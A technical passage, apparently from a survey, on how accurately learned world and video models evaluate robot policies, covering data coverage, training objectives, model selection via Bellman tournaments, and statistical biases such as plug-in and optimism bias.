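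At γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. Even with δ_data = 0, guaranteeing that the model overestimates a policy's value by at most 10 requires p ≤ 0.00025, which means the policies can differ in at most one choice in 4,000 in any state. Total variation has the same weakness with continuous actions as with images. A policy that always moves the gripper one millimetre further than the logged policy would have p = 1. The bound is therefore more useful for a training method that changes its policy in small steps than for a team that wants to test an unrelated policy.

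### TrajWorld: pretraining on 80 other environments

*Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* tests whether data from other environments can supply the missing coverage. Its model, TrajWorld, works with sensor readings rather than images. The developers pretrained it on 1.3 million trajectories from 80 simulated environments, collected from agents that explored at random or out of curiosity, agents that were still learning, and experts. They then fine-tuned it separately on each of 15 D4RL datasets, which cover HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The pretraining data excluded these three environments but included similar robots from other simulators.

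The environments have different numbers of sensors and joints, so TrajWorld treats each reading as a separate item and sorts its value into one of a fixed set of intervals. It receives no label for the environment and infers the dynamics from up to 20 steps of history. This design mattered, because the same pretraining made an ensemble of ordinary networks worse at evaluating policies.

To evaluate each target policy, they ran it in the model for 2,000 steps from about 1,000 logged starting states. They used DOPE's D4RL domain, where policies often leave the data. The table shows their rank correlations averaged over the three robots.

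| Data for fine-tuning | Rank correlation without pretraining | Rank correlation with pretraining | Robots with a lower absolute error after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.71 | 0.84 | 2 of 3 |
| Partly trained policy | 0.91 | 0.74 | 1 of 3 |
| Everything an agent did while partly training | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0 of 3 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1 of 3 |
| Expert | 0.65 | 0.94 | 3 of 3 |

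Over all 15 datasets, pretraining raised the average rank correlation only from 0.82 to 0.85. The benefit came mostly from the expert data, where it appeared on all three robots, probably because an expert's log contains almost no stumbles or falls, while the pretraining data contain many. Pretraining harmed the ranking on some other datasets, and the reason is less clear. On Hopper with data from a partly trained policy, for instance, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.31. Each result used three random seeds, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

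Pretraining on similar robots may help more than pretraining on a wide variety of them. The developers also pretrained a smaller TrajWorld on 45 datasets from Walker2d robots with altered mass, friction and other properties. This lowered the absolute error on four of the five standard Walker2d datasets, whereas pretraining on the 80 environments lowered it on only two. The developers argue for variety because pretraining still helped on three test datasets after they removed the two data sources closest to the test robots. But the remaining sources also included walking robots.

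TrajWorld's coverage is also limited because its intervals span only from the lowest to the highest value in the training data. If those data come from poor policies, the model can't predict the higher rewards that a better policy would earn. The TrajWorld paper suggests that this is why the model was slightly worse than some other methods at picking the best policy.

### Why demonstrations leave out failures

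Robot datasets often resemble the expert data in this test, because they consist largely of demonstrations for policies to imitate. The operator is trying to complete the task, so the gripper approaches the cup from a sensible direction and holds it firmly. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) notes that contacts in successful episodes are mostly static and similar, while slips, collisions and missed grasps are more varied and harder to predict. If a new policy closes its gripper a centimetre too early, it leaves the data at the moment that determines whether the task succeeds.

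More demonstrations of the same kind may not teach a model what other actions would do. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) proves this for a simplified case in which every situation x appears in the data with a single action, π(x). For any predictor f(x, a) of the outcome, we can define a second predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which ignores the action it receives. Both make the same prediction for every logged example, so the data can't distinguish them. For example, if every logged robot that reached a cup gripped it firmly, a model could fit the data by learning that cups rise when a gripper is near, without learning what a firm grip does. Fitting such data therefore doesn't force a network to learn the effects of actions, though the network may still learn about them from related situations.

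The natural remedy is to add failures to the training data, but some failures are more useful than others. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Cosmos Policy, a video model that also predicts how likely an action sequence is to succeed. One version learned from 140 new failures of a robot policy in LIBERO. The other learned from 140 altered demonstrations that failed. In these, the robot repeated a successful episode in the simulator up to a chosen moment and then, for example, overshot the object or let go too soon. Both versions also learned from the same 580 altered demonstrations that still succeeded.

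On 484 held-out failures, the version trained with altered demonstrations scored the original successful actions 0.124 higher on average than the failed ones. The gap was 0.014 for the version trained with policy failures and 0.003 for a model trained with neither. Altered demonstrations show two outcomes from the same situation, which ordinary data lack according to the proof. However, the test failures came from the same kinds of alteration, which favoured this version.

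The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. Xu and colleagues trained another version for longer, with altered demonstrations from one of LIBERO's four task groups. In that group, the chance that the model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure rose from 50% to 74%. It reached 63% and 59% in two other groups and stayed at 49% in the group with the longest tasks.

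Other work combines several sources of training data. *ProWorld* (2026) uses demonstrations, rollouts of robot policies and simulated failures. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses both scripted errors and failures from half-trained policies, on the grounds that these policies fail at critical moments, for example by releasing an object slightly too early.

### PlayWorld: letting the robot play

Yin and colleagues instead had a robot collect its own varied data. A vision-language model proposes a task based on what is on the table, such as pushing an object or putting a carrot in a bowl, and a general-purpose robot policy attempts it. The vision-language model varies the wording because unusual verbs and descriptions make the policy behave differently. When an object drifts towards the edge of the robot's reach, the policy receives an instruction to bring it back. The system ran for up to eight hours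 without supervision.

Yin and colleagues collected 30 hours of robot play with three sets of objects, including a bowl, blocks and a towel. For comparison, people steered the robot to produce demonstrations and free play. All the models started from the same video model, which had already been trained on DROID. To test them, Yin and colleagues replayed the actions from 533 clips of policies and people controlling the robot, and sorted the clips by what happened in them. The table gives the LPIPS distances (lower is better).

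| What happened in the clip | Demonstrations, 6 h | Human play, 6 h | Robot play, 6 h | Robot play, 30 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

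The six-hour columns are the fairest test of coverage because they use the same amount of data. Replacing demonstrations with robot play reduced the distance by only 2% on successful clips, but by 18% on missed grasps and 13 to 14% on slides, slips and collisions. An average over successful episodes would have hidden nearly all of this difference. Going from 6 to 30 hours reduced the distance by a further 13% on successes but only 3% on missed grasps, so for missed grasps the type of data mattered more than the amount.

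Yin and colleagues then evaluated 18 policies in closed-loop rollouts, having varied the amount and quality of the policies' training data so that their performance would differ. Each policy had 20 real and 50 generated trials. The success rates in the model trained on robot play had a Pearson correlation of 0.877 with the real ones (approximate 95% interval 0.69 to 0.95). Even a perfect simulator would have a correlation below 1, because success rates measured from 20 real trials are subject to chance. Success rates in the models trained on human data matched the real ones less closely.

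Human play gave the least accurate results of the three data sources in this test, although it had beaten demonstrations on most of the replayed clips. Yin and colleagues suggest that varied data can reduce accuracy if they don't match what policies do. This fits the definition of concentrability, which depends on how often the data contain the target policy's states and actions, not on how varied the data are overall. The result may not hold for a very different policy, which could still reach states or take actions outside this data. The policy that collected the play data, π0.5, is closely related to π0, the starting point for some of the evaluated policies, and the objects were the same.

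Yin and colleagues did test new objects, but measured only video quality. As they added more kinds of object to the play data, LPIPS fell from 0.099 to 0.071 on unseen fruit and from 0.098 to 0.064 on unseen blocks. The first third of the added objects brought roughly 70 to 80% of the improvement.

### Realistic images of unfamiliar scenes

Ordinary video is a much larger source of pretraining data than robot play, but it usually has no record of actions. *DreamDojo* (2026) compares ways of learning from human video, testing on objects and actions missing from the robot data. Training the model just to continue the videos helped only marginally. Inferring a stand-in for the action from each change between frames worked much better, with results closer to those from real action labels. In a similar comparison, *LAWM-3D* (2026) found that human video helped a robot world model more than robot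 video did, and that using both helped most. Both comparisons measured the quality of predictions, not the accuracy of policy evaluation.

Pretraining of this kind teaches a model what kitchens, cups and towels look like, even ones that no robot in the data has touched, but not how slippery a particular cup is. A video in which the cup slips from the gripper can look as realistic as one in which it stays put, though only one is correct. The training data contain evidence about which will happen in a familiar scene, but in an unfamiliar one the model may produce the outcome that was most common in its data, with no visible sign that the evidence for it is weak.

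*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a model that was given an image of a new maze. The model reproduced the player and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a different maze from its training data, so any rollout from there would follow the wrong walls. In the paper's comparison of image compressors, a general-purpose one from the video model Wan 2.1 restored images of ten new tasks as accurately as images of familiar ones. It only compresses and restores frames, so its success shows that a system can draw a new scene well without modeling what actions do there.

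Even a small change to a known scene can expose the difference. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) moved, turned or resized objects in simulated scenes to look for nearby pairs of scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped. It then ran the same policies in seven world models. On the tasks for two-armed robots, 95.2% of the models' responses understated how much the success rate changed. A team that relied on these models would overestimate how robust its policy is to changes such as a displaced basket.

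Fine-tuning on a modest amount of data from a new task can restore much of the lost prediction accuracy. After pretraining on 200 simulated tasks, Hansen and Wang's model did far worse on ten new tasks than a baseline that repeats the last frame. After fine-tuning on 50 episodes per task, it beat this baseline by 2.7 decibels if the episodes came from random actions, 2.8 if they came from experts and 3.9 if they came from people playing freely. Half of the test episodes were human play and half came from experts, so the test favoured those two sources. The model had only 350 million parameters, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results extend to larger models and real robots.

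## Does a model that predicts better also evaluate better?

Engineers usually train a dynamics model to predict logged transitions as accurately as possible on average, but a policy's estimated value depends on only some of those predictions. Suppose two video models simulate a robot trying to pick up a cup. Model A shows the grasp correctly but blurs the background, so 90% of its pixels are off by 5 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Model B renders everything correctly except that the gripper closes a centimetre short of the cup, so 0.3% of its pixels are off by 50 levels. The mean squared pixel error is 0.9 × 5² = 22.5 for A and 0.003 × 50² = 7.5 for B. B's error is a third of A's, but B gives a score of 0 to a policy that usually succeeds.

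### Evidence from small dynamics models

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied control, in which a planner searches the model for actions with a high predicted reward and carries them out in the real environment. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a running half-cheetah, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward its planner earned. Planners tended to earn more with models that had a higher likelihood on expert trajectories, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data from the whole state space.

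Lambert and colleagues also built a model that predicts well but leads to poor control. They started from a cart model whose planner earned a reward of 176, then adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. This shows that a model with a good likelihood can still lead to poor control, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because they searched for this one deliberately.

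Control is a harsher test than evaluation because the planner's actions change with the model. Zhang and colleagues kept the policies fixed. On each of four tasks, they estimated the values of the same policies with 48 autoregressive and 48 independent Gaussian models, and calculated how well each model's estimates correlated with the true returns. Models with a low validation loss were generally accurate evaluators, but among models with a higher loss, the loss was a poor indicator of accuracy. The loss was a reasonable guide for choosing between autoregressive models but a poor one for choosing between Gaussian models, which usually had higher losses. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the loss becomes informative only once a model captures the dynamics faithfully.

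On ball insertion, however, their best autoregressive model had a clearly lower loss than the best Gaussian one (−5.62 versus −4.74) but ranked the policies less accurately. Their datasets also had good coverage, and held-out loss is an even weaker guide to how well a model evaluates policies when the target policy reaches states and actions that the data doesn't cover.

### Which prediction errors change the estimate

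An exact formula shows which errors matter. Let U(s) be the target policy's value from state s inside the model, and assume that the rewards are known. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, derive a result that we can write as

V_model − V = Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ E[ E_model[U(s′)] − E_real[U(s′)] ]

The outer average is over the states that the target policy reaches and the actions it takes at step t in the real world. A prediction error therefore affects the estimate only if the policy reaches that state and takes that action, and the predicted next state has a different value from the real one. If the real next state is a firmly held cup with U = 0.9, and model B predicts an empty gripper with U = 0, this step lowers the estimate by 0.9. Model A's blur does not change the estimate if the policy acts the same on blurred frames and the judge still recognises success. In video, even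 errors in the background can matter if the policy reacts to them.

Value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts the second condition into the training loss. For a value function v, the loss is

average over the log of ( E_model[v(s′)] − E_real[v(s′)] )²

The right v is unknown, so the method guards against the worst v in a chosen set. Voloshin and colleagues object that the average is still over the logged states and actions, not over those of the target policy. Their own loss adds a weight w(s, a) for how much more often the target policy meets a situation than the log does:

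L(w, v) = average over the log of w(s, a) · ( E_model[v(s′)] − v(s′) )

Training picks the model that minimizes the largest |L| over all candidate pairs of w and v. If the candidate sets are rich enough to include the right pair for every model under consideration, the error in the policy's value is at most γ times that largest |L|. Voloshin and colleagues report that this evaluates policies more accurately than existing model-based methods. However, the weights can't help where the log has no data.

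### Value equivalence and the cost of generality

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a model can safely ignore. They call a model value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions v, if

E_model[ r + γv(s′) ] = E_real[ r + γv(s′) ]

in every state, for every policy and function in the sets. To evaluate one policy exactly, it is enough that this holds for that policy and its true value function. The model can be wrong about everything else. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes value-aware learning as a related approach that compares the model and the environment under the best available action instead of a given policy's actions.

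*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives a simple example, a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static gives every policy the right value but predicts the images badly. Maximum likelihood would push a network to use its capacity on the static. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one.

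The more policies and tasks a model must evaluate, the less it can ignore. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a transition table has 360 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues show that equivalence for m sufficiently different policies and k independent functions leaves at most 10 × (40 − mk) of them free. With 2 policies and 10 functions, at most 200 remain free. With 4 policies and 10 functions, none do, and only the true model qualifies. This limits the appeal of a single video model that evaluates any policy on any task. A team testing one policy on one task can ignore a towel's folds if they don't affect that task, but a general evaluator will eventually face a task where success depends on them.

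### Training against the worst policy

Dann, Mansour and Mohri consider a team that doesn't yet know which policies it will test. They set up a game in which one player chooses the model and the other looks for the policy whose value the model gets most wrong:

minimise over models the maximum over policies of |V − V_model|

Searching over all policies directly is impractical, so they replace the second player with a critic, a function that detects differences between real and predicted transitions. The error in any policy's value is at most the critic's loss times a constant that depends on coverage. They also prove that finding the worst policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the critic's error at that step. The solution is a policy that visits states where the model is wrong, and new data from those states can correct the model.

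In their experiments on simple control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that matter for policy values by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Dann and colleagues show that ordinary likelihood can also limit the value error if the team measures it on data from the adversarial policies, so the choice of data matters as well as the choice of loss. Like DAgger, however, the method needs new real data, so it doesn't suit a team that has only logs.

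### Which video metrics track correct outcomes

*GigaWorld-1* tests which automatic metrics for video models identify good evaluators. More than 100 teams submitted world models to a public challenge. The models generated 324,000 video segments, which form roughly 11,000 to 16,000 closed-loop episodes of 20 to 30 segments each. People scored complete episodes. An episode scored 3 if it had the same outcome as the real trial and looked right, 2 if the outcome matched but the video was flawed, 1 if the outcome was wrong but the video was stable, and 0 if both were bad. The table shows how some automatic metrics correlated with these scores across submissions.

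| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Subject Consistency | Whether objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity | Whether depth, lighting and occlusion look plausible to a vision-language model | 0.86 |
| Instruction Following | Whether a vision-language model sees the requested action, object and result | 0.84 |
| Semantic Alignment | Whether text descriptions of the generated and real videos match | 0.11 |
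| Interaction Quality | Whether contact and forces look plausible to a vision-language model | −0.11 |
| Photometric Consistency | Whether pixel textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| Background Consistency | Whether the background stays stable | −0.45 |

A steady background was thus a bad sign. The GigaWorld-1 team's explanation is that a model can score well on the last two metrics by generating a still image and ignoring the actions. This may be incomplete, because the team says both metrics already penalize too little motion. The Interaction Quality result is more worrying for evaluation, because success in most manipulation tasks depends on contact, and the vision-language model's scores for contact did not help identify accurate world models.

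The high correlations at the top of the table are partly due to how the human score works. A clean video earns an extra point whether or not the outcome is right. A model that produces flawless video but gets the outcome right half the time averages 2, the same as a model that produces flawed video but always gets the outcome right. A team that needs only success rates would much prefer the second model. The scores also measure agreement episode by episode and don't directly test whether a model ranks policies correctly.

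The same problem affects one of the team's conclusions about training data. Adding internet and physics videos to robot data raised the average of seven automatic metrics from 0.565 to 0.614, and the team recommends this mixture. But most of the gain came from Photometric Consistency, which rose by 0.31 and correlates negatively with the human scores. The average of the other six metrics fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612, although Subject Consistency, the best predictor, rose by 0.02.

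### Action encoding and memory

GigaWorld-1 also compares ways of giving the robot's actions to the same small video model. It scores each by how closely the generated arm follows the real arm's path, with higher scores being better. The model scored 0.158 with no action input and only 0.162 with cross-attention, in which the network can look up the actions as a separate list of inputs. The paper suggests that information about appearance overwhelmed the actions. Feeding the actions in as image-shaped features through a side network raised the score to 0.257.

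The best method scored 0.353. It draws the gripper's planned position as an image, aligns it with the camera view and stacks it on the noisy frame that the model will denoise, so the network doesn't have to learn where in the picture an action should appear. This comparison covers only the arm's movement, and a model can move the arm correctly and still get the grasp wrong.

Memory made 40-second rollouts much more realistic. The version with memory always keeps the first frame, along with summaries of recent, intermediate and distant history. In the last eight seconds, its Fréchet video distance, a measure of how far generated videos are from real ones, was 98, compared with 321 for the same model without memory. Results on short clips were a poor guide to results on long rollouts. Of the five models without memory, Stable Video Diffusion (SVD) had the most realistic individual frames in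 the first eight seconds and the least realistic in the last eight, by the corresponding measure for images.

### Lower image error without better evaluation

Scardecchia and Yang trained five world models and measured both the image error of each and its agreement with real success rates, which allows a more direct comparison. Each model has its own autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores frames. In three of them, the decoder also receives an earlier frame, from which it can copy whatever hasn't changed. The table gives the perceptual error (LPIPS, lower is better) on familiar data and the correlation with real success rates across policies and tasks, with ten and with two denoising steps.

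| Autoencoder training | Error, 10 steps | Correlation, 10 steps | Error, 2 steps | Correlation, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General images only | 0.208 | 0.57 | 0.250 | 0.21 |
| Robot frames | 0.194 | 0.51 | 0.232 | 0.21 |
| Robot frames, with earlier frame | 0.176 | 0.49 | 0.198 | 0.15 |
| Same, plus recovering the action | 0.160 | 0.57 | 0.162 | 0.51 |
| Same, plus predicting the next compressed frame | 0.169 | 0.62 | 0.177 | 0.67 |

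Giving the decoder an earlier frame reduced the error by 9% at ten steps, but the correlation didn't improve. This resembles the example of models A and B, since the earlier frame mainly helps with parts of the scene that stay the same, and those rarely decide whether a grasp succeeds. The models with the best and worst images at ten steps had the same correlation, 0.57.

Two models with almost the same perceptual error can also differ greatly as evaluators. The second model in the table had an error of 0.194 and a correlation of 0.51 at ten steps, while the third had an error of 0.198 and a correlation of 0.15 at two steps. With standard errors of up to 0.10, the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain this gap in correlation, though it could explain most of the differences at ten steps. Scardecchia and Yang trained each model only once for this test, so they can't tell how much the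 correlations would change with another training run.

They attribute the better evaluation to the two extra objectives, which train a model to represent how the scene changes in its compressed frames. Image error is still worth measuring, since the two models with these objectives also had the lowest errors, but a team could not have told from it that the third model was a worse evaluator than its images suggest.

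### Choosing a model without true values

When outcomes are random, comparing world models' predictions with held-out transitions can favor the wrong model. This matters when a team has several world models that give the same policy different success rates, and no real trials of that policy to show which is right. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem. Suppose a cup ends up at either 0 or 10 cm with equal probability. If the team samples predictions from a perfect model, half will miss the real outcome by 10 cm, for a mean squared error of 50. A false model that always puts the cup at 5 cm has an error of 25. Comparing likelihoods avoids this problem, but many complex simulators can't compute the probability of an outcome.

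An alternative is to check whether each model's values are consistent with the log. For each model i, the team runs rollouts from logged states to estimate the target policy's Q function inside that model, Qᵢ. For a correct Q function, the error

eᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, a′)

averages zero in every situation, with a′ chosen by the target policy as in FQE. Individual errors aren't zero, because the next state is partly random. Squaring them before averaging therefore penalises a correct model for real randomness.

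For example, suppose a robot tries to lift a cup and drops it half the time. The task always succeeds if the robot holds the cup and always fails if it drops it. With γ = 1, the correct values are 0.5 before the lift, 1 with the cup held and 0 with it dropped. The squared errors over an episode sum to 0.25 on average. For an incorrect model with values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.25, they sum to 0.165 on average, so this test would select a model that overestimates the success rate by 20 percentage points.

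Bellman tournaments get around this by multiplying each error by a test function before averaging, and squaring nothing. The random part then averages out. Liu and colleagues' method, LSTD-Tournament, uses the candidates' own Q functions as test functions and picks the model with the smallest worst-case average. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, use the differences between candidates instead. With h = Qᵢ − Qⱼ, candidate i's score is the largest value over all rivals j of

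| average of h(s, a) · eᵢ | − ¼ | average of h(s, a) · (h(s, a) − γh(s′, a′)) |

If rival j is close to the truth, h is close to candidate i's actual error, so the first term is large wherever i is wrong. The second term limits the influence of bad rivals. In the lifting example, with averages taken per episode, the first term is about 0.10 when the false model is the candidate and the correct model is the rival, and 0 when they are swapped, so the correct model wins the tournament.

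Van der Laan and colleagues compared the methods on Liu and colleagues' Hopper tests, where the candidates are simulators with different gravity or amounts of noise, and on D4RL data, where the candidates are 60 FQE estimates. The table shows the mean absolute error of the selected policy values. The D4RL errors are fractions of the range between the worst and best policies.

| Selection method | Hopper, 15 candidates | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, 5 candidates | D4RL |
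|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament with differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.60 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unscaled | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.59 |
| LSTD-Tournament, scaled | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.60 |
| Squared errors | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.73 |

Both tournaments clearly beat squared errors, but an error of 0.60 on D4RL is still more than half the gap between the worst and best policies. The figures are not enough to tell whether most of that error came from the candidate models or from the selection among them. A tournament can only choose from the models it is given, and in Liu and colleagues' main Hopper tests, one of those models was the true environment. When they removed it and used increasingly different simulators, every method's error grew. Poor coverage also roughly tripled the new tournament's error.

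The guarantee for the new tournament requires the logged data to resemble the target policy's behaviour closely enough. A simple sufficient condition is γ²C < 1, where C is the largest factor by which any state-action pair can become more common when the target policy takes over from the logged data for one step. At γ = 0.99, C would have to be below 1.02. Van der Laan and colleagues describe this condition as stricter than necessary and offer a version of the tournament with importance weights that doesn't need it. That version requires an estimate of how often the target policy visits each situation, and it did worse than the unweighted version on the 15-candidate Hopper tests, with an error of 2.31.

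For video models, the computation needed to estimate Q values is a further obstacle. Liu and colleagues used 3,200 logged transitions, two values per transition and 128 rollouts per value, or 819,200 rollouts for each policy and model. If each rollout were a 30-second video generated in real time, one machine would need about 284 days. A team could use far fewer rollouts, but the values would be noisier. The rollouts would also have to start from single camera images, which may not show the full state.

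## Does a learned model score policies too high or too low?

A learned model can systematically score policies too high or too low, depending on the cause of the error. The main causes are a small sample, a model of the wrong form, training data with few failures, and a judge that counts failures as successes. These affect the score even when the team chose the policy in advance, and picking the policy with the highest score adds a further upward bias.

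### Bias from a small sample

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step in which it holds a cup, and the gripper keeps its hold with probability p = 0.9 at each step. After the cup falls, the reward is 0 forever. With γ = 0.95, the value of holding the cup is

V = 1 + γp + (γp)² + … = 1/(1 − γp) = 1/0.145 = 6.90

An analyst who doesn't know p can estimate it as the share of logged steps in which the grip held. This estimate is right on average, but the value calculated from it is not. With ten logged steps, there is a 35% chance that the grip held every time, which makes the estimated probability 1 and the estimated value 20. If the grip held nine times, the estimated value is 6.90, and if it held eight times, it is 4.17. Going from nine successes to ten raises the estimated value by 13.1, while going from nine to eight lowers it by only 2.7. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimated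 value is 10.65, which is 54% too high.

Statisticians call this plug-in bias because it comes from plugging an uncertain number into a curved formula. The direction of the bias depends on how the formula curves. The table shows four tasks, each with the probability estimated from ten samples.

| Task | True value | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 1 per step while holding a cup (0.9 chance of keeping it) | 6.90 | 10.65 |
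| Pay 1 per step until a drawer opens (0.9 chance that it stays shut) | −6.90 | −10.65 |
| Hold a cup for ten steps in a row (0.9 chance at each step) | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Open a drawer within three tries (0.5 chance per try) | 0.88 | 0.84 |

If the reward is -1 per step instead of +1, the same error makes the model score the policy too low. The model again scores the policy too high on tasks where every step must succeed, but too low on tasks that allow several tries.

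Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, derived an approximate correction for any environment with a finite number of states:

average estimate ≈ Y + γ²XQY + γXB

Y lists the true value of each state, and P is the matrix of true transition probabilities under the policy. Each entry Xᵢⱼ of the matrix X = (I − γP)⁻¹ is the expected discounted number of visits to state j when starting from state i. Q is the average of P̃XP̃, where P̃ is the error in the estimated transition matrix. B matters only if the reward depends on the next state, because the same samples are then used to estimate both the rewards and the transition probabilities. To correct an estimate, the analyst subtracts the last two terms, with estimates in place of the unknown true quantities.

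For the cup, B is zero and the bias formula reduces to γ²p(1−p)/(N(1−γp)³), where N is the number of samples. With 100 samples, the formula gives 0.27, close to the exact bias of about 0.28. With ten samples, it gives 2.66, but the exact bias is 3.76. In practice the correction is even smaller, because the analyst has to use the estimated p. If the grip held all ten times, the estimate of p(1−p) is zero, so the correction is zero when the value estimate is worst. With ten samples, the corrected estimate still averages 9.39.

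An earlier paper by the same team, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, gives a formula for Q that explains where the bias comes from:

Qᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ/Nᵢ) · (Xⱼᵢ − Σₖ PᵢₖXₖᵢ)

Nᵢ is the number of logged transitions out of state i, and Xⱼᵢ measures how often a rollout returns to i after moving to j. If a rollout never returns to i, Xⱼᵢ is zero for every state j it can move to from i. The bias therefore comes from reusing the same wrong probability. If the analyst estimated the chance of holding the cup at each of the ten steps from a separate sample, the estimate for the whole task would be exactly right on average. A neural network is more like the single shared estimate, because an error about one property, such as how slippery a cup is, can affect its predictions at every step.

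For a fixed policy, this bias is usually smaller than the random error from the same limited data. With N samples, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the standard deviation to 1/√N. In the cup example with 100 samples, the standard deviation is about 1.5, roughly five times the bias. Mannor and colleagues also measured both on the records of 1.72 million customers of a mail-order firm, where the policy decides who receives a catalogue. With samples of about 1.6 million observations and γ = 0.98, the bias averaged 0.42% of the value and the standard deviation 3.33%. At γ = 0.996, they were 2.38% and 5.26%.

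The 2004 paper concludes that removing the bias helps little because the noise is larger. This probably also holds for video models when the robot makes common movements, which appear many thousands of times in the training data. But N is the number of examples of the relevant situation, not the size of the whole dataset, and a particular kind of contact may appear only ten times.

### Bias from a model of the wrong form

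More data removes plug-in bias, but not the error caused by features of the world that the model can't represent. For example, a camera image may not show whether a cup is wet. Suppose the gripper always keeps hold of a dry cup but keeps hold of a wet one with probability 0.8 per step. If half the logged steps involve wet cups, a model given only the current image learns a probability of 0.9, which is the correct average. The model then predicts that the robot will hold a cup for ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. If half the cups are wet, the true probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.55.

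The same omission can also make a policy look too good. Suppose half the drawers are locked, and the others open with probability 0.8 per try. The model learns the average, 0.4, and applies it to every try, even though a failed try makes it more likely that the drawer is locked. It therefore predicts that three tries will open the drawer with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78. The true rate is 0.50, because extra tries don't help with a locked drawer.

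These directions are the reverse of those in the table. With a small sample, the estimate varies between samples while the true probability stays fixed. When objects differ in a hidden property, the true probability varies between objects, but the model uses a single number for all of them. After two failed tries, a model with a memory of earlier frames could learn that a drawer is probably locked, but it could not identify wet cups in advance.

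Testing the model on held-out single steps would not reveal this bias, because those steps have the same average of 0.9 or 0.4. Similarly, Mannor and colleagues point out that using one part of the data to choose a policy and another to evaluate it doesn't remove the error from assuming the wrong functional form, because both parts produce the same error.

A larger network of the same form may not help either. Zhang and colleagues compared autoregressive dynamics models with models that treat the state dimensions as independent, varying the network size of both. Even small autoregressive models predicted held-out transitions better than large independent ones. The independent model also made very large errors on peg insertion, despite having 1.5 million logged transitions to learn from.

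### Bias from data with few failures

The most discussed bias in video models is towards success. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call it optimism bias in *MiraBench* and define it as the share of failing action sequences for which the model generates a success. To measure it, they take a working action sequence and alter it so that it should fail, keeping the starting image the same. The six alterations are a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, an unsteady contact, a tilted wrist and an approach that overshoots the object. They found the bias in all 12 model configurations they tested.

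They attribute it to the shortage of failures in robot data, which lets a model rely on what usually happens in a scene. They write this as

p(video | image, actions) ∝ p_prior(video | image) · p_residual(video | image, actions)

Suppose success is nine times as likely as failure given the image alone, and a clumsy action lowers those odds by only a factor of three in the model. Success is then still three times as likely as failure, so the clumsy action succeeds in 75% of the model's videos.

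Xu and colleagues measured the bias in Cosmos Policy's predictions of success. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the released model gave 79% of verified failures a score above 0.5. Fine-tuning on altered demonstrations, including failed ones, reduced that share to between 30% and 43% across four training runs.

They also tested a real robot arm that picks up and places a cup, using two versions of the video model Ctrl-World. One learned only from successful episodes of the task, and the other also learned from altered episodes that the robot had carried out. For 30 action sequences that failed in reality, the first model's predictions were closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure in 27 cases, compared with 10 for the second model. This measure probably overstates how often the models wrongly predict success. For half of these sequences, people saw a success in 8 of 15 videos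 from a model trained only on successes, while the automatic measure counted 13. After the model was trained on the altered demonstrations, people saw no successes and the measure counted 6.

A model can have a low rate of false successes and still be inaccurate. On LIBERO's longest tasks, the released Cosmos Policy scored only 2.5% of failures above 0.5, but it scored 99.7% of successes at 0.5 or below. The same model was thus too optimistic about one group of tasks and too pessimistic about another. The pessimism may be partly due to its scores discounting a success by the number of steps remaining. Training can also make a model pessimistic. When Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered demonstrations as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded, the model's scores for successful actions averaged 0.147, compared with 0.582 with correct labels.

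### Bias from a lenient judge

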